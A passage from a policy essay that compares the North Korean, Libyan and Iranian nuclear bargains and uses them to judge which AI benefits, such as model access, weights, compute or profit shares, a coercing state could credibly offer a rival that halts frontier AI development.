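This order let both sides keep their main leverage at first, which made the arrangement easy for both governments to accept but also easy to leave. North Korea could wait to account for its past plutonium until much of the new plant was built, and the United States could withhold the nuclear components until inspectors had that account. In the meantime, North Korea kept its reactors and fuel rods and could restart the program within months, and the United States could stop the oil just as quickly.

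The two large reactors offered to North Korea would have had roughly eight times the combined capacity of those it stopped running or building, which would have totaled about 255 megawatts. The offer was worth less than this suggests, because engineers doubted that the country's decrepit grid could carry the new reactors' output unless someone also rebuilt the power lines.

The American promise was also less firm than it sounded, because it depended on other countries' budgets. In the Framework, the United States undertook only to "make arrangements" for the reactors and to organise a consortium that would pay for them. It founded that consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), with South Korea and Japan in March 1995. KEDO later wrote that the United States had agreed to "finance and construct" the reactors. KEDO's founding agreement, in "The World and Japan"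 Database (1995), specified two reactors of a South Korean design. South Korea agreed to pay about 70% of an estimated $4.6 billion and Japan about $1 billion, while the United States paid mainly for oil.

Regional disputes then repeatedly slowed the work. North Korea objected to taking South Korean reactors. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground on the South Korean coast while trying to pick up a reconnaissance team, and in 1998 Japan suspended its contributions for a time after the North fired a rocket over it. Negotiators had finished only five of the 14 further protocols the supply contract required when the Congressional Research Service described the project's "periodic deadlocks". Republicans, who had won control of Congress weeks after the signing, called the deal a reward for bad behaviour and reluctantly funded the oil. KEDO did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until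 August 2002.

That October, American officials told North Korea that they knew it had a secret program to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans admitted it, but Pyongyang later denied having done so. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors that month and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It then restarted the reactor and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods. In October 2006 it tested a bomb, a few months after KEDO abandoned the reactors it was building with about a third of the work done.

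North Korea had said the freeze meant giving up electricity, and it wanted compensation. It blamed its exit on delays to the reactors and on American hostility. President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and a leaked American nuclear policy review named it as a possible target. Under the Framework, Washington was supposed to give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. North Korea's complaints had some basis, but it had begun acquiring centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from Pakistan in the late 1990s, before Bush took office.

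### Did the Agreed Framework fail?

Critics of the Agreed Framework say that North Korea took the oil and cheated. They argue that it never intended to disarm, and that the benefits helped a brutal government survive a famine while it looked for another way to build a bomb. John Bolton, a senior State Department official in 2002, wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence on North Korea's uranium enrichment was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the agreement.

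Defenders of the agreement say it delayed North Korea's plutonium program by eight years. North Korea extracted no plutonium from the stored fuel rods and produced no more at Yongbyon between 1994 and 2002. It also never finished two much larger reactors, which by American estimates could eventually have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and the half-built structures decayed beyond repair. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, argues in his book *Hinge Points* (2023) that abandoning the agreement because of North Korea's uranium enrichment was a serious mistake.

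The two sides are partly judging the agreement by different goals. It failed to end North Korea's ambition, but the freeze did well at limiting how many bombs North Korea could make. The small reactor alone could have produced about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so the freeze prevented perhaps eight bombs from that source and five more from the rods, not counting the larger reactors. The United States contributed roughly $400 million to KEDO, or $50 million a year. North Korea did have an enrichment program, but in 2002 it consisted largely of purchases and early work, and North Korea did not show Hecker a working plant until 2010.

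Nobody knows what would have happened if the United States had confronted North Korea over enrichment while continuing to supply the oil. The secret program might have grown until North Korea had both enriched uranium and two foreign reactors. But ending the agreement immediately ended the freeze on plutonium and gave the United States no new control over enrichment. The evidence suggests that the freeze was worth having even though North Korea cheated. Similarly, benefits that delayed a target's most dangerous AI work for several years, without changing its ambitions, might be valuable to a coercer that wanted time to make the technology safer.

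### Libya: full surrender for a return to normal relations

Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, had been under pressure for much longer. American aircraft bombed his country in 1986. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992, after investigators accused two Libyans of bombing a passenger jet over Lockerbie, Scotland, an attack that killed 270 people. The UN lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya had handed over the suspects and agreed to pay the families up to $2.7 billion, but American sanctions remained.

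Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq over its supposed weapons of mass destruction. In October, Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, which made the nuclear program hard to deny. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles.

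Libyan negotiators wanted assurance that Washington would accept Gaddafi's government if he complied. In a 2005 article, *Who "Won" Libya?*, the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue that the bargain depended on the United States seeking a change of policy rather than a change of regime. Bush said that leaders who abandoned weapons of mass destruction would find "an open path to better relations". This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and neither Washington nor London committed to staying out of a future Libyan civil war.

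Libya received some benefit within weeks of each large concession, whereas North Korea waited years for the reactors it had been promised. In January 2004 an American plane flew centrifuge components and documents out of Libya, and in February the United States lifted its ban on travel there. A ship took most of the remaining equipment in March, and the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in April. In 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Foreign oil companies also returned to the country.

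Nuclear technology was a small part of what Libya received. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Libya in 2007 that included a possible reactor to desalinate seawater, but nobody built one. Libya also complained that other rewards were slow to arrive. In late 2009 it held back its last shipment of highly enriched uranium for about a month, and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told American diplomats that the United States had not delivered the military and economic cooperation he expected. After shipping the uranium out, Libya had no comparable leverage left.

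Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq for Gaddafi's decision to disarm. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, argued in the *New York Times* in January 2004 that an explicit offer of benefits in exchange for disarmament had mattered more, and that Libya had been looking for such a deal for years. Gaddafi's government said it had chosen freely. The timing fits both the American explanations, since the talks opened just before the invasion but followed years of contacts over Lockerbie, and sanctions had badly hurt Libya's oil industry. Gaddafi may have disarmed to get sanctions relief, with fear affecting mainly when he did it.

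He also had comparatively little growth and defence to give up by halting, which is the quantity the first section calls E. Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the same Pakistani network that supplied North Korea, but much of the equipment was still in crates. A state with working AI laboratories would lose far more by halting.

In February 2011 Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi. As his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. American, British and French aircraft began bombing on 19 March, and NATO soon took over the campaign. Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

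Other governments drew conclusions within days of the first bombs. North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick in which the West had used promises of security to disarm a country before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Gaddafi had handed over his nuclear equipment and received almost nothing. When Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for talks with North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang responded furiously.

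Disarmament did not protect Gaddafi when he faced a revolt in 2011, and other rulers deciding whether to disarm have to consider that they might face one too. Defenders of the intervention reasonably argue that NATO acted out of fear of a massacre, which had nothing to do with the 2003 bargain, and that Libya had been years away from a bomb that might have deterred anyone. In the first section's terms, the United States kept its promises to stop the pressure and to supply benefits, but its promise of later restraint was too vague to bind it. After 2011, the added chance of later subjugation, s, probably rose for every offer to a government that feared being overthrown.

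### Iran: sanctions relief for limits on enrichment

Iran had built an enrichment program partly in secret, and dissidents exposed it in 2002. For most of the next decade the United States insisted that Iran stop enriching altogether, while Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. The pressure on Iran also grew. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, American sanctions cut Iranian banks off from much of the world, and Israel threatened air strikes. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Natanz.

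A breakthrough came in 2013, after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president on a promise to ease sanctions and American negotiators accepted that Iran might keep some enrichment. Iran and six powers reached an interim agreement that November and the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, 3 to 5% of the uranium in most power reactor fuel, and usually about 90% of the uranium in bombs. Iran agreed not to enrich beyond 3.67% for 15 years, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges.

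Iran acted first, shipping most of its enriched uranium to Russia, dismantling the centrifuges, and filling the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed these steps, and the other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. Iran's oil exports soon roughly doubled, to more than 2 million barrels a day. Investment was disappointing because the United States kept its other sanctions and foreign banks feared American fines. Rouhani's government explained the deal as a way to end sanctions while keeping enrichment, and Khamenei, who distrusted the Americans, permitted it as a tactical concession.

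President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles or Iran's armed allies in the region. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association notes that he left even though Iran was complying. European governments tried to preserve the trade but could not protect their companies from American penalties. After waiting a year, Iran began to exceed the limits in stages. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to IAEA figures reported by Davenport (2026) in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. That was enough for perhaps ten bombs if enriched further.

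Abandoning the deal had led to a much larger danger by 2025, several years before the main limits on enrichment would have expired, though critics can argue that the deal was poor because it only postponed the danger. For Iran, the lesson concerned b, the chance that a coercer delivers what it promises. The United States provided real benefits for about two years and then withdrew them, although Iran had kept its own promises.

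### Foreign fuel instead of enrichment

Trump wrote to Khamenei in March 2025, setting a 60-day deadline for a new agreement and warning of military action. By one account, he demanded that Iran dismantle its entire nuclear program and offered to lift sanctions and normalise relations in return. Talks began in Oman on 12 April. Iran offered to return temporarily to 3.67% enrichment in exchange for frozen funds and permission to export oil. In later steps, it would have accepted permanent limits and wider inspections for further sanctions relief.

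One proposal was for Iran to enrich uranium in a joint venture with Arab states and American investors. The venture could have supplied Iran with nuclear fuel while letting its neighbours monitor the plant from inside. But Iran wanted any such plant on its own soil, and the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, denied that the idea was under discussion. Iran also hoped to interest American companies in building at least 19 reactors in Iran. The United States went back to demanding zero enrichment, and 52 senators urged Trump to accept nothing less.

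On 13 June, shortly after the 60-day deadline passed, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. Negotiators had planned to meet again two days later. American bombers then struck three nuclear sites. Iran suspended inspections at the bombed sites, and its remaining enriched uranium was probably buried beneath them.

The United States and Iran began talking again in February 2026, while the United States moved more forces to the region. The American demands had hardly changed. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium, and accept limits with no expiry date. Iran refused but made a counter-offer. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* relayed a version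 in which Iran would pause enrichment for three to five years, join a regional consortium, and then enrich only to 1.5% for medical research. Davenport heard of a more ambitious plan that allowed enrichment up to 20% after the pause but no accumulation of enriched uranium gas. On 26 February, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, reported substantial progress.

Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Trump urged Iranians to "seize control of your destiny" (Davenport 2026, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*). American officials justified the attack partly by saying that Iran had refused "free nuclear fuel forever".

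Of the three cases, this offer came closest to guaranteeing access in place of a national program, but its terms remain unclear. Witkoff told Fox News that the United States would pay for Iran's fuel during a ten-year halt to enrichment, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. TASS adds that earlier reports had described fuel for power plants, but Witkoff spoke of research reactors in a briefing to journalists. Ten years of fuel for medical reactors is a very different offer from permanent fuel for every power station. If the Americans were this inconsistent in private, Iranian officials could not have known which offer they were refusing.

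Witkoff said that Iran called free fuel "an assault on our dignity". He inferred that Iran wanted enrichment for other purposes, arguing that a state that only wanted medicine would take the fuel. Davenport replies that Iran had long regarded enrichment as a sovereign right under Article IV of the NPT, and that it had little reason to trust a government that had left the last deal and joined an attack during talks. American fuel would also have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block. Witkoff does not appear to have explained how he would overcome this, or how the United States would assure Iran of uninterrupted supply. Iran had also had bad experiences with foreign supply. For example, it held a stake in a French enrichment company but never received fuel from it.

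The refusal therefore reveals little about Iran's motive, because a government that wanted a bomb and one that merely distrusted its supplier would both have refused. Iran's motive was also unclear in keeping seven to eight years' worth of fuel at Tehran's research reactor, which the United States had supplied in the 1960s. Witkoff treated the stock as a hidden step towards a bomb. Davenport points out that the IAEA had tracked it openly, and suggests that Iran kept a reserve partly because it had struggled to buy fuel in the past. A target that stores supplies in case of a cut-off can look to the coercer as if it is preparing to cheat.

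The free fuel was also worth far less than the sanctions were costing Iran. A reactor the size of Bushehr, Iran's only large power reactor, uses fuel worth tens of millions of dollars a year. At their worst, the sanctions of 2018 cut Iran's oil exports by about 2 million barrels a day. At $60 a barrel, that is nearly $44 billion a year, hundreds of times the value of the fuel. Even if Iran had fully trusted the offer, free fuel alone would have been small compensation for giving up the program. Sanctions relief mattered much more, but Iran could not be sure how long that would last either.

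It was also unclear whether accepting would prevent an attack. Witkoff had told Iran that it could discuss missiles with its neighbours separately, yet American officials later cited the missiles as a reason for war. The US director of national intelligence told Congress in March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment program since the 2025 strikes. Iran had not fully complied, since it was still blocking some inspections and keeping its uranium, but its leaders could reasonably have thought that q, the chance of harm after compliance, was quite high. Davenport thinks that by the third round only complete capitulation could have prevented the war.

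### From the June memorandum to December 2026

The war led to a different bargain. A ceasefire began in April, and on 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that mediators from Pakistan and Qatar helped arrange. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. Iran would also reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. The two sides left enrichment for further talks.

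Both sides could still reverse their concessions, since Washington could end a waiver at will and Iran could close the strait again. Fighting resumed on 8 July, three weeks after the signing, following Iranian attacks on commercial ships. Each government accused the other of breaking the truce. The memorandum did not last long enough to show whether Iran would dilute its uranium in exchange for the waivers.

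On 26 September Trump said he had rejected Iran's latest proposal (Ravid, *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal*, 2026). Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, disclosed that the United States had offered in earlier talks to sell Iran uranium for a civilian program (Dominican Republic Post, *Mike Waltz*, 2026). In October the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council called Iran's enriched uranium a national asset and ruled out sending any of it abroad (EconoTimes, *Iran Rules Out Uranium Transfers as Pakistan Seeks to Revive U.S.-Iran Talks*, 2026).

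In November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya of a plan under which Iran would enrich uranium to 3.67% at home, dilute its stockpile and readmit inspectors. Iran would receive $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen money, and the United States would end a naval blockade of Iranian ports. The report relied on unnamed sources, and no government had confirmed it. If the report was accurate, the United States had returned, after two wars, to the enrichment level it accepted in 2015, and Iran had more reason to distrust it than before.

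By late November, Iran and the United States were arguing over which issue to take up first. Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after the United States met its conditions, including an end to the blockade (Arab News, *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US*). The United States wanted any initial talks to cover the nuclear program. On 1 December, a Qatari official said mediators were still trying to restart negotiations (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

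### What separated the offers that worked

The best comparison is between Iran's responses to different offers, since the country and the dispute stayed the same. Iran refused to give up enrichment entirely before 2013 and again in 2025 and 2026. It accepted strict limits in 2013 and 2015 that let it keep a small program. North Korea likewise accepted a freeze that left its reactors standing. Libya gave up everything, but it had no working program to lose. These cases suggest that what a coercer demands may matter more than how much it offers. In an AI bargain, a target that would never close its laboratories in exchange for a set of benefits might accept inspected limits on its most dangerous research for the same benefits. The Iranian comparison is imperfect, because Iran's leaders, its stockpile and its experience of American promises had all changed by 2025.

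Targets also responded to relief that came quickly. North Korea began receiving oil within three months, Libya regained trade within four, and sanctions on Iran ended on the day the IAEA confirmed its compliance. The reactors promised to North Korea were the largest benefit in any of the bargains, but they were still mostly unbuilt after eight years and gave it little reason to stay in the agreement.

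But ending sanctions is different from providing a new benefit. In the first section's inequality, sanctions are part of the harm, H, and lifting them after compliance lowers q, whereas a new benefit enters as bB. Libya and the 2015 deal therefore mostly show that targets respond to a believable promise to end sanctions they already face. The main evidence about new benefits comes from the oil and reactors promised to North Korea and the fuel that Iran refused. If an AI coercer lifted its own ban on chip sales, that would be sanctions relief, as in Libya, whereas guaranteed access to new AI models would be closer to the oil promised to North Korea.

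Political survival mattered to the governments of all three countries, and technology could not provide it. Libya's negotiators sought acceptance of their government, North Korea asked for assurances against nuclear attack, and Iran faced an American president who called on its people to take over while American aircraft were bombing the country. A coercing state that wants to reassure its target with benefits probably has to stop threatening the target's rulers first.

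Three cases can't establish any of this firmly. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, counts at least 21 occasions when states threatened sanctions or force to stop nuclear proliferation. These three are not a random sample, since they are famous partly because the parties reached agreements. All three targets complied at first, but even if such offers secured initial compliance only half the time, three randomly chosen targets would all comply one time in eight. The United States was the main coercer each time, so the outcomes may reflect changes of president in Washington as much as the benefits offered. The cases also influenced one another. North Korea and Iran both watched what happened to Gaddafi, and each had a reason to cite his death whether or not it had changed their plans.

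## Which AI benefits could be guaranteed, and would they answer the target's fear?

The bargains with North Korea, Libya and Iran mostly offered oil, reactors and an end to sanctions. A coercer with advanced AI could offer a wider range of benefits, which differ in how quickly the coercer could withdraw them and how much they would strengthen the target.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts AI benefits into resources, access and financial proceeds. Resources are what developers need to build AI systems, such as computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Access means using a finished system through an app, through an API (a connection that sends requests to a model on the provider's computers), or by downloading the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Proceeds are the money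 AI earns, which companies or governments could pass on as cash, shares or grants from a global fund. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold.

Dennis and colleagues wrote mainly about poorer countries, but they also consider a case close to this one. If the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might offer its competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be protected. They warn that such an offer would be politically harder and riskier than helping poor countries. Even the easier kind of sharing has been small so far. From January 2020 to September 2023, the American export-import bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

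The table lists six offers that a coercer could make to a rival.

| Offer | What the target gains | Who can revoke it, and how fast | Does it add military power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a frontier model | The best available help with software, science and office work | The provider or its government, within minutes | Some, since the model can write code and analyse intelligence, but the provider can watch and block requests |
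| Remote access to an older or narrower model | A cheaper general service, or expert help in one field such as medicine | The provider or its government, within minutes | Little, if the field is harmless |
| A frontier model's weights | A copy to run and modify on its own chips | Nobody, once the target has copied them | A great deal, since the target can remove the safeguards |
| Computing power for running models only | Capacity to serve its own people and companies | In the cloud, the provider within minutes; for chips on the target's soil, nobody quickly | Depends on the models it runs |
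| A share of AI profits | Money for any purpose | The payer, at the next payment | Indirectly, since money buys weapons |
| A seat in decisions | Early warning, influence and perhaps a veto | The host, at the next meeting | None directly, though a veto could restrain the coercer |

Remote access is the safest of these benefits for the coercer to give, because it can cut the target off at any moment. That also makes remote access one of the least reassuring benefits for the target. Model weights would reassure the target more, but the coercer could not take them back after handing them over, so some proposals would deposit them with a third party instead.

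### When a benefit becomes power

Benefit-sharing makes the recipient better off without much changing the balance of power between it and the giver, while power-sharing changes that balance. Access to a medical model is clearly benefit-sharing, whereas giving a rival the weights of a frontier model, or a veto over how the coercer uses its own models, is clearly power-sharing.

Many offers fall somewhere between. A yearly payment of $1 billion would hardly affect China's military position, but a permanent claim on a tenth of American AI profits might eventually pay for a navy. Remote access to a general model is also ambiguous, because a model that can repair a hospital's software can probably find flaws in a power company's software. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a provider might leave out the capabilities most relevant to national security, but they expect this to be difficult, and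 the restricted service would be worth less.

A state that halts a leading AI program gives up future military strength as well as income, so a payment in income alone leaves it richer but militarily weaker. If its leaders believe that superintelligence will decide the military balance, they may accept nothing less than a share in control. But a coercer that hands over power may strengthen the rival it was trying to stop. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) in which some kinds of sharing make a race more intense. Technology from the leader helps the laggard catch up, and a state that would have stayed out of a hopeless race may decide that it can now win.

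The coercing state can therefore probably accept power-sharing only after the target's program has stopped and inspectors can confirm it. A target that wants its share of power first will like this sequence no more than the Soviet Union liked the one the United States proposed for nuclear control in 1946.

### Which fears does access answer?

Access to AI services directly addresses the fear of being kept poor. A target that halts its own program but can still use the best models would lose some profits and skilled jobs, though its factories, banks and hospitals could keep improving. A country that mainly wants AI for economic growth might not care much who trains the models.

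Access does much less for a target that fears attack. A foreign model could help the target's engineers find weaknesses in their networks, but the provider might see every weakness they found. The provider could also withdraw the service at the start of a war, when the target would need it most.

A government afraid for its own survival may even see the service as a danger. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and an uncensored American model would break that rule when answering questions about sensitive history. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States has presented its AI policy as a defence against authoritarianism, which conflicts with the Chinese Communist Party's emphasis on sovereignty and political stability. The coercer could let the target censor the service, as foreign companies in China already censor some products, but this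 would embarrass the coercer politically at home.

The target may also fear losing rank. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. China's Ministry of Commerce responded by accusing Washington of technological hegemony and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A government that holds this view would probably see an offer of American services as an attempt to secure that monopoly. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) raises a similar concern on behalf of poorer countries, arguing that sharing may reproduce dependency and that the United States could use it to reinforce its dominance.

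American policymakers have given Beijing some reason to think they care about being ahead for its own sake. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the Centre for the Governance of AI recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. If no lead is ever large enough, the target cannot expect the pressure to end, however far behind it falls.

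### Relative gains

Political scientists have long argued over whether states care about what they gain or about what they gain compared with others. In a 1988 article, "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation", Joseph Grieco argued that a state may refuse a profitable deal because its partner would profit more and might later use the advantage against it. He expressed this as

U = V − k(W − V),

where U is the value of the deal to the state, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the gap worries it. A state with k = 0 looks only at its own gain. Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies.

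Robert Powell gave a different explanation in 1991. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but they first choose how much to trade and then whether to attack. If states would lose little enough by fighting that war is a real option, the state that gained more from trade can use its advantage to conquer the other, so the weaker state refuses to trade. If they would lose too much, the gap in gains doesn't matter and both states trade. On this account, k depends on whether force could be worth using.

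That is a problem for benefit-sharing under coercion, because the coercer has already shown that it considers force worth using. But hacking a data center is much less extreme than conquest. A target with a secure nuclear arsenal has good reason to think that invasion would be too damaging for any attacker, so it could tolerate a large economic gap. It would lose that confidence if it accepted Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence could disarm it.

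One reply is that if AI makes economies grow very fast, a modest share of a much larger world economy could be worth more than an equal share of a smaller one. Suppose the target and the coercer each have an economy worth 100. If both run their own AI programs and waste some of the gains on racing and sabotage, assume that each grows by 12% a year and reaches 311 after ten years. If the target instead halts its program in return for access, assume that it grows by 15% a year and reaches 405, while the coercer grows by 20% and reaches 619. The target is then 94 better off than it would have been in the race, but it trails the coercer by 214. By Grieco's formula, it should accept only if k is below 94/214, or about 0.44.

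Faster growth thus makes both the deal more valuable and the gap more threatening. Which effect is larger depends on how easily the coercer could turn wealth into military control. The reply works well for a country that never expected to lead in AI, but much less well for a near-equal that would be giving up its position.

The calculation changes if the target's program would fail anyway. If sabotage held the target's growth to 5% a year while the coercer still grew by 20%, the target would end at 163, so accepting access would make it richer and also narrow the gap. A target concerned about relative gains therefore has a reason to resist a coercer that can't enforce its demand, but to accept the services from one that can.

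### Is there a line like the one between fuel and enrichment?

A nuclear supplier can offer a country reactor fuel while asking it not to enrich uranium, because a reactor cannot enrich anything. The obvious equivalent in AI is to let the target use computing power to run finished models (inference) while forbidding it to train new ones.

But the same chips can usually both train and run models. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' computing jobs to check that nobody is training a dangerous model, and that future chips might have built-in controls, though these need much more research. Classification is easiest when training looks different from running a model, but training increasingly involves running models. In post-training, developers improve a model that has already learned from text, often by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding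 the successful attempts. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and projects that it will use 55% by late 2026. It projects the share for pre-training, the initial learning from huge amounts of text, to fall from 67% to 7% over the same period.

Inference can also be dangerous. In intelligence recursion, the threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, finished models do the AI research. A target could keep every promise about training for months while its permitted models designed the next generation. An agreement that allowed inference would still need rules about what the models could do.

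Distillation blurs the line further. Developers use answers or worked examples from a strong "teacher" model to train a "student" model, which is usually smaller. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to generate material in other languages, then refining and scoring it before training smaller models. By February 2026 another group was using an American model's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate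 several AI agents on a programming problem.

Distillation attracts developers who are short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but they have struggled to enforce these restrictions. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies had more than 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 28.8 million of them, between 22 April and 5 June 2026, to operators linked to Alibaba. Nobody has independently verified the counts. Another of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

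Distillation would be hard to police under a guarantee. The Alibaba figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. Spread over almost 25,000 accounts, that is about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. If a guarantee gave 100 million people in the target country five requests a day each, the same amount of distillation would make up only about one request in 800. The provider could look for suspicious patterns, but only by reading a great deal of the country's traffic.

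Distillation is more like reprocessing used nuclear fuel than enriching uranium. Suppliers guard against reprocessing by counting the fuel rods and sometimes taking them back, as Russia agreed to do with fuel from Iran's Bushehr reactor. An AI provider cannot take back an answer once the target has saved it, so it can only refuse to supply more.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. NDTV quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers describe it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers who use it still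 need computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

This limit should reassure a coercer that truly fears only superintelligence. A student trained mainly on a teacher's answers is unlikely to far surpass the teacher, so a target could distil for years without being the first to build something uncontrollable. A coercer that wants to preserve its lead has much more to lose from distillation, because every useful answer helps the target catch up. The target could therefore infer something about the coercer's motives from how strictly it polices distillation. The target would find it easier to believe a coercer that banned training above a certain size but tolerated some small distilled models. It could also keep running those models if the coercer broke its word.

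### How much is access worth to a state that is months behind?

A frontier model's value to the target depends on how good the target's own models are. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the recent gap at six and a half months.

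Other measurements of the gap differ. Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by four months on average, and by eight points in score. But it also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is nearly seven months. Progress comes in jumps, so converting points into months is only a rough guide.

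The gap looked smallest in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, which reported on an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 83.4 for one of Anthropic's models. At least six models scored above 81, so the test may no longer distinguish well between the strongest ones.

More recent evidence suggests that China is losing ground. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts Kimi K3's successor at 47 on that index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It says the gap could reach nine months as Washington restricts rented chips and American companies obstruct distillation,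 but part of its case relies on an Epoch AI figure of six to seven months that covers only hacking skills. On Epoch AI's own index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), while SCSP gives Kimi K3 a score of 158. The difference would be about 14 months of progress, but Moonshot has since released a better model.

Six and a half months is a reasonable working figure for the recent past. If each year of progress in frontier models eventually raises a country's output by 1%, having every model six and a half months sooner would be worth roughly $110 billion a year to China, which produces about $20 trillion a year. Economists disagree widely about AI's effect on growth. The head start would be worth about $22 billion a year if the increase were 0.2%, and over $500 billion if it were 5%.

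The guarantee adds only that head start. If China closed its frontier laboratories and used American models for ten years, it would receive ten years of progress, but most of that progress would only replace what its own companies would have achieved. In the first section's inequality, the replacement offsets much of the economic loss in E, but not the loss of security or control.

An older model would be a bad offer to such a state. Providers might prefer to share a model a year behind the frontier because it would be safer. But China's own models are only six and a half months behind, so switching would lose it five and a half months of progress, worth about $92 billion a year on the 1% assumption. A country three years behind would gain two years from the same offer. The model on offer has to be newer than what the target could build itself to be worth anything in exchange for a halt.

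This estimate leaves out computing power, which may be worth more to China than better models. Running a model for a whole economy takes many chips. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Remote access to models would help meet China's need for computing power because the models would run on the provider's chips. Licensed chip sales could also meet that need, but at greater risk to the coercer.

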